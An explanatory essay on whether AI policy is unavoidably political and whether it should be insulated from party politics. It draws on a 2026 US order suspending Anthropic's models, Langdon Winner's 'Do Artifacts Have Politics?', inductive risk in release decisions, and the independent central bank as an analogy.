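# Is AI policy unavoidably political, and should it be kept out of party politics?

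## What "political", "partisan" and "polarised" mean in AI policy

AI policy consists of the laws, orders and official decisions that govern how companies build, release and use artificial intelligence. Some writers hold that voters and the people they elect must make decisions about advanced AI, because those decisions determine who gains power and who bears risk. Others would keep technical and safety decisions away from parties and elections, because party conflict can block sound rules or undo them after the next election. Much of this disagreement depends on the words "political", "partisan" and "polarised", which people use loosely. The question of whether a government may stop the release of a powerful AI model helps to distinguish them.

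The US government took such a decision on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to withhold its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals. The order was unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It was an export control, a rule that normally keeps sensitive technology from going abroad. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The company understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports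 that Amazon had taken the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and that Anthropic had 90 minutes to act. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

For about two weeks, Anthropic could sell neither model while its competitors went on selling theirs. Military advantage was also at stake, because a model that finds weaknesses in software can be used for attack as well as defence, and the government wanted to keep this one out of foreign hands. The order immediately affected the work of Anthropic's foreign employees, who also lost access. In the longer run, the timing of releases matters to anyone whose tasks such models can do. The order also shifted risk among bystanders. A hospital with an undiscovered flaw in its records system never agreed to the release of a model that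 could expose it. But withdrawing the model can hurt the same hospital, because the people who defend its systems use such tools. Anthropic said that defenders rely every day on the level of capability that the jailbreak revealed.

People weigh these things differently, and the government's choice binds them all. A political decision is exactly that, a binding collective choice that distributes power, benefits or risk among people who disagree. (The political theorist Langdon Winner went further and argued that some machines distribute power by their very design.)

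### Political, contested, partisan and captured decisions

A decision can be political without anyone arguing about it in public. Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, decides how capable at cyber operations a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The government classifies the testing process behind that threshold. Outsiders can hardly dispute a threshold they cannot see, even though it determines which models come up for government review.

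Politicisation turns a matter into an object of open dispute, and this soon happened to the rest of the same order. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other partners get it, and section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licence. Critics doubted that the arrangement was voluntary, especially after the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. Opinions did not divide neatly by party. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from a progressive think tank, and Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a centre-right one, both conclude that it was licensing in all but name. Free-market analysts quoted in CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* welcomed the disclaimer but worried about officials picking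 "trusted partners". The White House was also divided. Kevin Hassett, director of its National Economic Council, had floated approving models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and colleagues pushed back, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

A decision is partisan when politicians' party predicts their position on it. On 11 December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to act against state AI laws, after some Republican legislators had failed to get a moratorium on such laws through Congress (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). Senate Democrats moved against the order, and Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced a bill to deny it federal funds. But Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that local lawmakers of both parties said they would keep passing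 AI laws. The order therefore split the Senate roughly by party, but split politicians outside Washington much less.

Capture, by contrast, happens when an industry, or one firm in it, steers a public decision to its own benefit at the public's expense. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for a government power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Amazon's access to the Treasury Secretary raises a similar suspicion. Neither case proves capture, because a rule that suits a large company may also be a good rule, and a warning from a competitor may be true.

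The distinction matters because moving a decision from elected politicians to a specialised agency can reduce parties' influence while leaving the agency dependent on companies for information and staff. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that the United States needs an agency able to "engage deeply with companies" on what they build and test. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI said in the same article that "regulation should never come from industry". An agency on Toner's model would have to work closely enough with companies to understand them while remaining independent enough to satisfy Leahy.

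### Two claims, and when they collide

One claim in this debate is that AI policy cannot avoid politics. Another is that governments should insulate some AI decisions from partisanship, which means protecting the people who make them from party pressure, by law or in practice.

Both can be true if "politics" means the distribution of power and risk, which every AI law affects, and "partisanship" means habitually siding with a party. A legislature could openly debate how much danger is too much and who may halt a release, then delegate individual cases to officials whom no party can instruct, much as many countries let a central bank set interest rates. Anthropic asked for something close to this when it objected to the June order. It supports a power to block releases under "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and only Congress can write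 a statute. The European Union already has a statutory power of this sort. *Article 93* of its AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The fact that AI policy is unavoidably political is even a reason to insulate it from party politics. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, so whoever grants it can reward political allies. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. The scenario is hypothetical, and the Center, which opposes the administration, concedes in the same article that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the same concern would apply under any president.

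On another reading, the claims conflict. Suppose testers find that a model helps a moderately skilled attacker break into a water utility, but also helps the utility's engineers find the hole before anyone uses it. No benchmark can determine how to weigh that risk against that benefit. If an official insulated from party politics decides, an unelected person has chosen who bears the risk. The decision is then insulated from the public too, because voters have lost their usual means of punishing a bad choice, which is to vote against the party responsible.

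The claims conflict more sharply when a law leaves more to the judgement of those who apply it. Deciding whether a risk is "unacceptable" takes a great deal of judgement, far more than checking whether a developer ran a required test. There are also ways to guard against abuse without insulating decisions from politics. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but with compulsory disclosure, review by courts and a possible override by Congress. The decision would remain political and be easier to contest.

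### Three forms of depoliticisation

Depoliticisation moves a decision away from elected politicians or from open dispute. In *Depoliticisation* (2006), the British political scientists Flinders and Buller divide the tactics for doing this into institutional, rule-based and preference-shaping forms.

In the institutional form, politicians set a broad aim and leave the running decisions to a body at arm's length. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte led in its original version, would partly do this. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license the outside organisations that verify developers' safety work, according to Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). But this officer would still be close to the president's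 administration, because the commerce secretary, a member of the cabinet, would appoint them. In October 2026 Trump announced an arrangement even closer to the president, a White House "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

The rule-based form binds the decision-maker to a criterion fixed in advance. The July 2026 text of *The Frontier Act* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An official applying that definition would not have to decide whether 40 deaths were tolerable, because Congress would already have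 decided. The threshold is still a political choice, since nothing in science favours 50 over 20. Small changes of wording also matter. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, left out the condition in state laws that the harm come from a "single incident". Without that condition, the definition could cover damage that builds up over many events.

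In preference-shaping, politicians persuade the public that circumstances have already settled the matter, so there is no choice to make and nobody to blame. Trump's promise to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence" states an aim, which people can dispute. It becomes preference-shaping when a speaker adds that rivals will build the same systems regardless, so slowing down is not an option. Advocates of a pause can use the same tactic if they treat catastrophe as certain unless everyone stops.

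Flinders and Buller regard "depoliticisation" as something of a misnomer, since the politics persists and only the place or manner of deciding changes. Other scholars stress that governments use the technique to escape blame for unpopular policies by passing them to less visible and less accountable bodies (Wamsley, 2024, *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*). *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, in Policy & Politics, criticises Flinders and Buller for looking mainly at ministers and neglecting actors outside the state.

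AI policy partly supports that last criticism. Until July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose which outsiders could use their strongest cybersecurity models, so private companies were making a political decision that no minister had delegated to them. The White House then began to dictate who got access, according to a CNBC report reprinted by ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although an official denied that it approves releases. The decision had moved to an elected president's staff but was still not open to public debate. The administration finalised its review framework in August without publishing it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders still did not know,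 including which models it covers.

### Polarised politicians and polarised voters

Polarisation is a growing distance between parties. It can occur among officials, among voters or both, and evidence of it in one group is only weak evidence of it in the other.

American voters look close together on the broadest question, whether AI needs safety guardrails. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent wanted them and 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. With support this high, the parties' supporters can differ only so far on guardrails. If three in ten respondents were Republicans and everyone who did not want guardrails were among them, 70 per cent of Republicans would still be in favour. But "guardrails" is a vague term. A voter who wants warning labels on chatbots and a voter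 who wants to ban superintelligence can both say yes, and they may disagree once a pollster mentions a policy's drawbacks.

Members of Congress have to agree on a text, and their record is more mixed. Two Republicans and two Democrats joined the sponsors of the Great American AI Act in supporting the draft in June 2026, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In September there was still no consensus and Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). By 4 December, only one of the three serious proposals to let the government block dangerous models, the SAFE AI Act, had a Republican sponsor, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet*. It would take votes over several years, rather than a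 handful of sponsors at one time, to show whether the parties are drawing apart.

The case for insulating AI policy from party politics depends partly on whether politicians or voters have polarised. If politicians are divided but their voters agree, an insulated agency might come closer than Congress to what the public wants. But if voters are divided, any decision the agency makes will overrule a large part of the public.

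### How the United States makes law

Division in Washington makes federal bills hard to pass because each one has to clear so many hurdles. A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces the bill, and the chamber refers it to a committee, which may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it on. Most bills get no further. A simple majority can pass a bill in either chamber, but senators can prolong debate indefinitely, and ending debate over their objection takes 60 of the 100 votes. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so a contested bill nearly always needs support from both. The two chambers must pass identical text, which the president then signs or vetoes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Unfinished bills lapse when a two-year Congress ends, so the sponsors of the December 2026 proposals will almost certainly have to reintroduce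 them in January.

There are ways around this. A procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by simple majority, but only if they concern spending, taxes or debt. Sponsors can also attach a measure to a bill that Congress feels it must pass, such as the annual defence bill. A president who cannot get a law passed can issue an executive order, which directs agencies to use powers they already have. Such orders can be issued quickly, but a later president can revoke them just as quickly. Trump campaigned on repealing President Biden's 2023 AI order and then did so.

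States can legislate without permission from Congress. The Constitution leaves them a general power to protect their residents' health, safety and welfare, and that power extends to companies based elsewhere that do business in the state. California, New York and Illinois have used it to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. A valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also displace state law expressly; lawyers call both preemption. An executive order cannot preempt state law without authority from a statute or the Constitution. Courts may also strike down state laws that discriminate against trade from other states, burden it excessively or violate free speech. Members of Congress now bargain over preemption. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September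 2026 combined a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

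## Why technology distributes power: from the tomato harvester to AI

Machines, like laws, can determine who gains and who loses power in a society, often without a vote. Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980, reprinted in a book in 1986) is the classic argument for this. Winner defines politics as "arrangements of power and authority in human associations" and what people do within them. He claims that many technologies could take several forms, and that the choice of form determines who gets what in a community. He also claims that some technologies require, or at least favour, a particular kind of authority wherever people adopt them.

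### The tomato harvester

From the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests a field of tomatoes in one pass. It cuts the plants, shakes the fruit loose and, in later models, sorts it electronically. Crews of farm workers used to walk the same field three or four times, picking only the ripe tomatoes each time. Because the machine handles fruit roughly, the researchers also bred sturdier but less tasty tomatoes for it.

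The harvester cut costs by roughly five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it only made sense on a large farm. Winner reports that the number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the tonnage rose substantially. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs in the industry. These figures can't show how much of the change the machine caused, because growers were also losing pickers. The Bracero programme, which brought Mexican workers to American farms on temporary contracts, ended in 1964.

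Nobody had to intend this outcome. Winner contrasts the harvester with the moulding machines that Cyrus McCormick II put into his Chicago reaper factory in the mid-1880s to break the skilled workers' union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, but by then they had helped him defeat the union. The harvester involved no such plan, and two researchers who studied the controversy, William Friedland and Amy Barton, specifically cleared its inventors of wanting to concentrate the industry. The inventors were working on a sensible problem, how to pick tomatoes cheaply. But agricultural colleges had for decades tended to favour the interests of big farms, and a $50,000 machine helped the farmers who could afford it.

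Lawyers for a group of farm workers sued the university for spending tax money on projects that benefited a handful of private interests. The university answered that accepting the charge "would require elimination of all research with any potential practical application". This answer has some merit, since almost any useful invention leaves somebody worse off. But Winner points out that people choose a machine's features as well as whether to build it, and that adding electronic sorters to the existing harvester changed its effect on wealth and power again. These choices get harder to reverse as people invest money in them and form habits around them, so he compares new technologies to acts of legislation and thinks they deserve the same scrutiny.

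### Nuclear power and the argument from necessity

Winner's claim about authority is more ambitious, and he gives it a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a technology cannot work without a certain social arrangement. His clearest case is the atom bomb, which is so lethal that it needs a rigid chain of command under any type of government. In the weak version, a technology merely suits an arrangement. Supporters of solar energy say it suits local self-government because a town can run its own panels, but they don't say it requires democracy.

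Nuclear power shows how a requirement might spread. If uranium ran short, power companies could recycle plutonium from their reactors, and thieves or terrorists might steal some. To prevent that, a government could run background checks on workers, tap telephones and plant informers, both inside and outside the industry. Winner cites a 1975 legal study by Russell Ayres, who expected that the case for infringing people's rights would "seem compelling" once the danger of theft was real. Each measure would be a reasonable response to plutonium that already existed, so a police state could develop without anyone setting out to build one.

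France has used recycled plutonium in its power reactors since the 1980s and is still a democracy, although it guards the material closely. That counts against the gloomiest version of the argument. It fits better with Winner's own distinction between the conditions a technology needs within its own operation and those it needs in the society around it. Strict authority inside the plant looks unavoidable, but the case that it must spread to the rest of society is much weaker.

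Winner also worries about arguments from necessity. Once a society depends on a large technical system, he writes, people answer any appeal to liberty or justice with "that's no way to run a railroad". The reply is sometimes correct, but it can also make a choice look like a fact of engineering, which is the preference-shaping that Flinders and Buller describe.

### The low bridges of Long Island

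Winner's most famous example has held up less well than the harvester. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and parks between the 1920s and the 1970s, put about 200 low overpasses across Long Island's parkways. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb, too low for twelve-foot buses. Winner, relying on Robert Caro's biography, wrote that Moses kept the bridges low to stop poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, from reaching his park at Jones Beach.

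In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, the sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999) traced the story to two interviews in Caro's book, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who spoke almost half a century after the event. Joerges found that American parkways banned buses and other commercial vehicles, so buses would have been kept off even if the bridges had been higher. Visitors could also take other roads to the beaches.

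The historian Thomas Campanella did, however, find that the 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway were substantially lower than 20 on other parkways of the time, as Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* recounts. Eastbound, Moses's bridges averaged 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, according to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*. Moses also blocked a railway line to Jones Beach. The measurements make Caro's story more believable, but because buses were banned, the bridges can have added little to the exclusion, whatever Moses intended.

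The harvester example does not depend on anyone's intentions, so Winner's argument about design still stands. Joerges calls Winner's less conspiratorial examples plausible. His deeper objection is that the shape of a thing rarely controls anyone, and that power depends on who has the right to own it, use it and keep others out. On Long Island, a traffic rule stopped the buses, and the low bridges were at most a backup. Similarly, if twenty small tomato farms had shared one harvester through a cooperative, more of them might have stayed in business. Applying Winner's argument to AI therefore requires looking at who holds rights over the technology as well as how it works.

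### Computing power, model behaviour and audits

Computing power is to AI what the $50,000 harvester was to tomato farming. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and most companies rent computing from a few very large firms rather than build their own data centres. According to Gina Neff's *Can Democracy Survive AI?* (2025), two US companies controlled 55 per cent of the world's cloud computing capacity in January 2025. Neff describes how Amazon used its early lead in online shopping to become a supplier of computing to other firms. Cloud capacity is only a rough guide to who can train the strongest models, since much of it is used for other work. Still, a university without enough computing power cannot build a rival model, even if the law allows it to.

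A model's behaviour is more like the electronic sorter, a design choice that remains after the decision to build. Developers decide which requests a model refuses and how it handles contested questions, and these choices have already drawn governments into disputes about neutrality. Developers also decide how much danger is acceptable. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that under current safety frameworks, the developer picks the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. The paper accepts that such safeguards are necessary, but objects that society should decide which risks are tolerable, not the party whose conduct is in doubt.

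Unlike farm machinery, an AI model can keep changing after people start using it. The philosophers Anthony Longo and Mark Coeckelbergh (2026) argue in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* that social media algorithms have politics in a different way from bridges because they constantly recalibrate. The same is true of a model that its developer keeps updating. Winner thought that choices about a technology become fixed soon after people adopt it, but an AI company can change how its model treats millions of users in an afternoon. The company controls these changes, though, and a user who preferred last month's behaviour usually can't keep it.

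AI models are also harder to audit than bridges. Caro's planner checked a bridge with a yardstick. An outsider can send prompts to a closed AI model, but needs the developer's cooperation to examine its training data, its internal workings or versions that are not on sale. Outsiders may also find it hard to verify a government's tests, such as the classified US tests for "covered" models.

### Does AI centralise power by nature?

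The political philosopher Mathias Risse thinks AI is political in the way traffic infrastructure is. Roads can bring people to work or cut them off from it, depending on where planners build them. He thinks AI can likewise strengthen democracy if people design it to. One of his examples is vTaiwan, an online process that helped authorities, citizens and companies such as Uber negotiate with each other. He also wants public digital spaces that work like parks and libraries, perhaps under publicly funded non-profits. He warns, however, that advances in communication have often helped autocrats. But we can learn little about frontier models from vTaiwan, because a small public body that can run a deliberation website cannot train a model that needs a data centre.

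Neff argues, in contrast, that AI has inherent tendencies towards centralisation and control. She points to the cloud companies and to the British police, who have scanned crowds with live facial recognition at a Beyoncé concert and a Formula One race. These are real concentrations of power, but they show what companies and police forces have done with AI under present laws and markets, not that AI must work this way. Neff ends by calling for digital technologies with democratic accountability at their core, which would be pointless if the technology ruled out such accountability. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that others can run and alter the models without permission. This spreads the use of AI much more than the ability to train a new frontier model.

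The evidence so far supports Winner's weak version, in which AI suits concentrated power but does not strictly require it. *Artificial Intentions* (Keymolen and van der Haak, 2026) applies both of Winner's claims to AI in government and comes to a similar position. Officials can shape AI systems around public values, as his claim about design implies, but the systems also need data, expertise and infrastructure. These needs encourage partnerships with private companies and call for new forms of coordination across government. For example, a welfare office that buys a system to detect fraud has to obtain records from other departments, find people who understand the software and probably run it on a company's servers. Some years later the office could still cancel the contract in principle, but the staff who did the work before may have left. The company would then have some power over welfare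 policy that no legislature meant to give it.

The plutonium argument may apply to AI better than the argument about markets does. If a model can find security holes in a hospital's software, a government will want to know who uses the model and to keep some tests of it secret. Each such measure can be justified on its own, and the United States has already taken some, including the June order against Anthropic. The French experience suggests that a country can keep strict controls on a dangerous technology and remain a democracy. But plutonium stays in a few guarded places, while hundreds of millions of people use AI models at work and at home, so it is harder to see where controls on AI would stop.

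### Why a test result cannot decide a release

According to an argument in the philosophy of science, the argument from inductive risk, even good tests would not take the politics out of deciding whether to release a particular model. Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the best-known statement of the argument. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Statistical conventions do not remove the need for this judgment, because the mathematics does not determine whether to test at the 5 per cent level or the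 1 per cent level.

For an AI model the argument fits into a short formula. Let *p* be the probability that the model is harmful, *H* the cost of releasing a harmful model and *D* the cost of withholding a safe one. Suppose that a correct decision costs nothing. Releasing the model then has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *D*. Withholding is the better choice when

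*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is the same as *p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

Suppose two officials accept test results that put *p* at 3 per cent. Both set *D* at 1, but one thinks releasing a harmful model would be 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one, and the other thinks it would be 9 times as bad.

| Cost of a harmful release | Threshold for withholding | Expected cost of releasing | Expected cost of withholding | Better choice |
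|---|---|---|---|---|
| *H* = 99 | 1% | 2.97 | 0.97 | Withhold |
| *H* = 9 | 10% | 0.27 | 0.97 | Release |

The officials have the same evidence but reach different decisions. At a 3 per cent chance of harm, anyone who thinks a harmful release is more than about 32 times as bad as a needless delay should withhold the model. Part of the officials' disagreement may be factual, for instance about how many hospitals an attacker could reach. The rest is about how much weight to give a patient's safety against the benefits of the model, which a test of the model cannot measure. The harms of release and delay also fall on different people, so adding them up assumes that a gain to one group can make up for a loss to another.

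The formula leaves out many complications that involve further value judgements. For example, a developer can release a model to vetted users first, which changes both losses, and some people refuse to use expected losses at all when a harm would be irreversible.

Further testing can sometimes make the disagreement irrelevant by pushing *p* below both thresholds. Bandana Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates when this happens. Suppose that a harmful model answers one prompt in 100 dangerously and an acceptable model does so for one in 200. If a model answers 520 prompts without a dangerous reply, the odds that it is harmful fall by a factor of nearly 14. A starting probability of 3 per cent would fall to about 0.2 per cent, and both officials would release the model. But if the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same clean result lowers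 the odds by only 23 per cent. The probability drops to about 2.3 per cent, and the officials still disagree.

Kaur audited eight sets of tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Tests that separate harmful models from acceptable ones more sharply would need far fewer trials. Until testers have such tests for catastrophic harms, how people weigh the downsides will matter most in the cases where a mistake would be worst.

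### Can experts report the probability and leave the decision to others?

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), published three years after Rudner's article, Richard Jeffrey agreed that scientists must make value judgements if their job is to accept and reject hypotheses, but he denied that this is their job. He thought they should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people act on it. A single finding bears on many decisions, and a mistake does more harm in some than in others, so no one standard of acceptance could suit them all. Given a 3 per cent chance that a model helps attackers, a ministry might delay the model's public release while a bank gives it to its own security team.

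Regulators have traditionally divided their work in much this way. Experts estimate the size of a risk, and whether and how to reduce it is then negotiated, as Heather Douglas describes in her dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998). For AI, a testing body would report the 3 per cent and somebody else would supply the 99 or the 9.

Rudner had anticipated the objection, and replied that to report that *p* is 3 per cent is to accept the hypothesis that *p* is 3 per cent, so the value judgement comes back. This seems too quick. A person can be 3 per cent confident of something without accepting a hypothesis about that confidence, much as a gambler can offer odds without a theory of odds. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, the philosopher Katie Steele agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but she defends his conclusion.

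A better answer starts with how experts arrive at *p*. Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive risk and values in science* that scientists risk error, and so need values, when they choose a method, describe their data and interpret it, well before they state a conclusion. Her examples come from studies of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Somebody has to classify the borderline slides, and calling them cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous.

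AI testers also have to judge borderline cases. Kaur notes that a stricter judge, who flags doubtful answers as harmful, raises the measured rate of harm without any change in the model. Testers also have to make assumptions about things they cannot measure, such as how much a model would really help an attacker. They can err on the side of caution, but *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly. Either way, testers have begun to weigh *H* against *D* before the official receives a number.

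Steele adds that advisers must express their beliefs in terms policymakers can use. A tester whose evidence supports only a vague range may have to choose between "low risk" and "moderate risk" on a form, and could reasonably consider the consequences of each label before choosing.

As Jeffrey's defenders can reply, testers should publish these choices and report *p* under both strict and lenient scoring, so that outsiders can see when a conclusion depends on the scoring. But a test involves too many small choices to report every combination, and an official who received forty probabilities would ask an expert which to believe. Separating the estimate from the decision is therefore a good habit that reduces the influence of experts' values but cannot remove it.

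Deciding whether to release a model therefore requires value judgements, which determine the threshold and, to a smaller degree, affect *p*. Who should make them is a separate question. A legislature could write a threshold into law or delegate the choice to an agency, and a panel of randomly chosen citizens could recommend one. At present, developers often set their own. Rudner drew no conclusion about elections. He wanted scientists to be precise about their value judgements, and hoped that a "science of ethics" would one day help them.

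To conclude that elected politicians must judge, and not just that somebody must, we need a further premise, such as that people who bear a risk should have a say in it through their representatives. Many people would accept that. To conclude that parties must judge, we also need to assume that the disagreement over 99 and 9 follows party lines or ought to. Nothing in the formula suggests that it does. A hospital administrator who fears an attack and a security engineer who fears losing a defensive tool may well vote the same way.

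## The independent central bank as a model for AI safety decisions

In most rich democracies, unelected central bankers already set interest rates, which affect everyone's job and savings, and ministers may not tell them what to do. Distrust of parties is one reason, but the strongest formal argument applies even if politicians are wise, honest and agreed on what they want. It requires only that the public can foresee what a government will be tempted to do later. If the same is true of AI, even an excellent legislature has a reason to give up some decisions about dangerous models.

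### Why a government cannot keep a promise of low inflation

Economists call the problem time inconsistency: the best plan today stops being the best once people have acted on it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. A government would rather nobody built there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. But people know that once houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be worth the money, so they build anyway and the government pays for the dams.

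Inflation works in a similar way. Workers and firms agree wages in advance, based on the price rises they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and output goes up for a while. A government that wants more output therefore has a reason to create more inflation than people expect, which workers and firms have reason to anticipate.

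Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation people expected, *k* the extra output politicians want above the economy's normal level, and λ the weight they give to output compared with inflation. Each point of surprise inflation adds a point of output. Politicians try to minimise the loss

*L* = ½π² + ½λ(π − πᵉ − *k*)²

The term ½π² is the cost of inflation, and the rest is the cost of missing the output target. (The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) sets out a close relative of this model, with unemployment in place of output.)

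By the time the government chooses π, firms have signed the wage contracts, so πᵉ is fixed. The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to π is zero:

π + λ(π − πᵉ − *k*) = 0, which gives π = λ(πᵉ + *k*) / (1 + λ).

The public can do the same calculation, so it expects the inflation that the government will in fact choose. Setting πᵉ equal to π gives

π = λ*k*.

Surprise inflation, π − πᵉ, is then zero, and so is the extra output.

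Suppose λ is 0.5 and *k* is 4, and people begin by believing a promise of zero inflation. The government's best choice is then inflation of 0.5 × 4 / 1.5, or 1.33 per cent, which raises output by 1.33 per cent. If people notice and expect 1.33 per cent the next year, the government chooses 1.78, and if they then expect 1.78, it chooses 1.93. Inflation settles at 2 per cent, where the government no longer gains by going higher and output is back to normal.

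A government that keeps its promise has a loss of 4 because it never gets the extra output it wants. Surprising people would cut the loss to 2.67, so the government is tempted to break its promise. If everyone expects it to give in, the loss is 6, because it has 2 per cent inflation and no extra output.

A government might keep its promise of low inflation to protect its reputation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, suppose that after a broken promise people expect high inflation for one period and then trust the government again. With the numbers above, a government that breaks its promise gains 1.33 this year and loses 2 next year, so it will keep its word if it values next year at more than two-thirds of this one. A government that has an even chance of losing an election, and does not care what its successor inherits, will break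 the promise because it values next year at half of this one or less. Reputation is a weaker restraint in Barro and Gordon's own model, where the benefit of surprise inflation rises in proportion to the surprise. In that model, one period of distrust cannot sustain zero inflation if the government discounts the future at all, and inflation ends up between zero and the level under free choice.

Elections make the problem worse, but they don't create it. Kydland and Prescott stress that even a policymaker who takes the whole future into account will give in, so short-sightedness is not the cause.

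### The conservative central banker

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) proposed handing monetary policy to somebody who dislikes inflation more than society does. If this central banker gives output a weight of *b* instead of society's weight of λ, inflation falls from λ*k* to *bk*. With λ at 0.5 and *b* at 0.1, inflation drops from 2 per cent to 0.4, and society's loss, measured with its own λ, drops from 6 to 4.08.

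It might seem best to find a banker who cares about nothing but prices. The trouble is that economies suffer shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil after firms have set wages. A banker with *b* at zero would let output take the whole blow. If shocks to output have variance σ², society's expected loss is

½*b*²*k*² + ½λ*k*² + ½σ²(*b*² + λ) / (1 + *b*)².

The last column of the table assumes shocks with a standard deviation of 3 points.

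| Banker's weight on output (*b*) | Average inflation | Society's loss without shocks | Society's loss with shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the same as society's) | 2% | 6.00 | 7.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 4.08 | 5.98 |
| 0 | 0% | 4.00 | 6.25 |

The ideal banker here has a *b* of about 0.14, which is stricter than the public but not extreme. In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, Rogoff (2021) describes the article's main lesson as a trade-off between credibility and flexibility. A fixed rule is more credible than a person but can't respond to events its drafters did not foresee. Milton Friedman wanted the US constitution to fix the growth of the money supply. Rogoff thinks this would have been a mistake, because changes in how people pay for things later made the demand for money very unstable. An AI law that judged a model's danger only by the computing power used to train it could go out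 of date in the same way.

### Evidence from central banks

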